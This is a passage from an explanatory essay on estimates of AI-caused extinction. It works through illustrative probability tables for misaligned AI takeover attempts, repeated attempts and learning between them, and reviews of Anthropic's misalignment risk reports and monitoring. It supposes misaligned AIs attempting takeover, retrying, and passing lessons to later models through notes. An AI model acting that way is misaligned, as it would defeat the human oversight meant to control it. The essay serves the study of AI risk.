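That doesn't prove that the superforecasters were also wrong about extinction. Unlike predicting AI progress, predicting how a struggle between AI and people would end also takes knowledge of wars and governments, which may be their strength. When the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most had not changed their minds. Still, for anyone who now considers general AI by 2070 almost certain, the relevant starting point is the table's third row, where the figures are 1% and 6%.

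Alexander had put the chance that AI causes extinction at 33%. He lowered it because of the tournament, but only to between 20% and 25%.

More recent estimates are no closer together. In 2025, Vermeer gave the usual range as 0 to 10% by 2100 and doubted that such figures help policymakers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some AI insiders use "p(doom)" to mean the probability of extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade. That is over 300 times the superforecasters' median of 0.03% for 2050, although it covers a period that ends 14 years sooner.

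### Putting numbers into the chain

These estimates are so far apart that it is more useful to ask how much human unpredictability could change any of them. We can answer this using the chain of four probabilities from the start of the discussion. The numbers in the next table are invented, though those in the first row were chosen to produce the AI experts' 3%. The takeover column multiplies the first three probabilities, and the extinction column multiplies all four.

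| Case | Capable misaligned AI exists | It attempts takeover | The attempt succeeds | Extinction, given success | Takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Success is half as likely | 50% | 40% | 25% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Success and attempts are both half as likely | 50% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 2.5% | 0.75% |
| Success is half as likely, but attempts are twice as likely | 50% | 80% | 25% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
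| Extinction after a takeover is half as likely | 50% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |

Halving the chance of success halves the estimated risk of extinction, from 3% to 1.5%. That would mean far fewer deaths on average, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two groups of forecasters. Lowering the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38% by changing only the chance of success would require cutting it from 50% to about 6%.

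If poor odds also deter the AI (third row), the remaining risk halves again, to 0.75%. But the benefit can disappear if people's erratic behaviour instead convinces the AI that it has to act soon (fourth row).

The second and fifth rows have the same chance of extinction, but a takeover is twice as likely in the fifth. Someone who cares only about whether people survive would be indifferent between them, but someone who also cares whether people stay in control of their future should much prefer the second. The RAND team's isolated communities and the forecasters' remote tribes make the world more like the fifth row, while successful resistance makes it more like the second.

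Halving is also probably an overestimate. Unpredictability helps less against a stronger AI, because its success depends less on guessing correctly what people will do. Suppose half of all attempts come from AIs of roughly human ability, which have a 10% chance of success, and half come from superintelligences, which have a 90% chance. The average is 50%, as in the first row. If human unpredictability halved the weaker AIs' chance to 5% but cut the superintelligences' chance only to 88%, the average would fall to 46.5%, and the risk of extinction would fall from 3% to about 2.8%.

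Several participants in the tournament copied the structure of an earlier chain like this one, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and put in their own probabilities. One of them suspected that people give about 50% to any step in such a chain that they can't picture clearly, and that the total therefore depends mostly on the number of steps. At 50% each, four steps give 6.25% and six give 1.6% for the same danger. The table is more reliable for showing how changing one probability affects the total than for estimating the total itself.

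### Fifty attempts

The chain treats the takeover attempt as a single event, but an AI that failed might try again, or other AIs might. Suppose each attempt has only a 2% chance of success. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

Even if defenders were right to expect each attempt to fail, at least one of the 50 would probably succeed. If the 50 attempts were certain to happen whenever a capable misaligned AI existed, the chance of extinction in the table would be 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.3, or about 9.5%.

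Unpredictability also helps less when attempts are repeated. If it halves each attempt's chance of success from 2% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds falls by less than half, from 64% to 39%. Over 500 attempts, it falls only from almost 100% to 99.3%.

These figures depend on the attempts being independent. At the opposite extreme, suppose there is a 2% chance that the defences have a flaw any AI could use, and otherwise no attempt can work. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is then still 2%. Real attempts would fall in between, since many would come from similar AIs facing the same defences.

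They also assume that nobody learns anything from a failure. If defenders repaired some weakness after every attempt, so that each attempt was 10% less likely to succeed than the one before, the total would drop to 18%, and even an unlimited number of further attempts would barely raise it. But the attackers might also learn from their failures, which could raise their chances again.

| What happens after each failure | Chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds |
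|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 64% |
| Defenders learn, and the next attempt's chance is 10% lower | 18% |
| Defenders learn in the same way, but only from every second failure | 31% |
| Attackers learn, and the next attempt's chance is 5% higher | 99% |
| Nothing changes until the fifth failure, when people put an end to all further attempts | 10% |

The third row matters because defenders learn nothing from a failure that nobody recognises, as when OpenAI's staff misread the first signs of the July 2026 attack. Attackers can lose lessons too. An AI that its developer deletes after a failed attempt can't pass on what it learned, unless it left notes or later models read about the incident. People can write reports and pass laws, so defenders ought to learn faster than attackers from failures that become public, though attackers may learn faster from those that stay hidden.

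The single chain doesn't show how unpredictability can help against repeated attempts. Changing a defence between attempts makes the attackers' experience less useful, even if it doesn't make the first attempt less likely to succeed. But careless changes may also remove something that was working.

### Why the risk is low for now

All of this concerns AIs more capable than today's. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the dangers from the models it had by 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

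Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that claim for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

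The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions.

The reviewers were relying on AIs being too weak to carry out a catastrophe, not on people's ability to stop one. AIs that can't yet run a takeover don't test whether human resistance would stop an AI that could. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR had already cited limited capabilities as one reason for judging the risk low.

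This reason will weaken as the models improve. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of the tasks that AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the length would grow about tenfold in a year. AI may also speed up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more private data, agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

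A separate question is what a developer would do if it could no longer show that the risk was low. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the latest version of its safety policy drops an earlier promise to slow down or stop in that situation, even if competitors carried on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.
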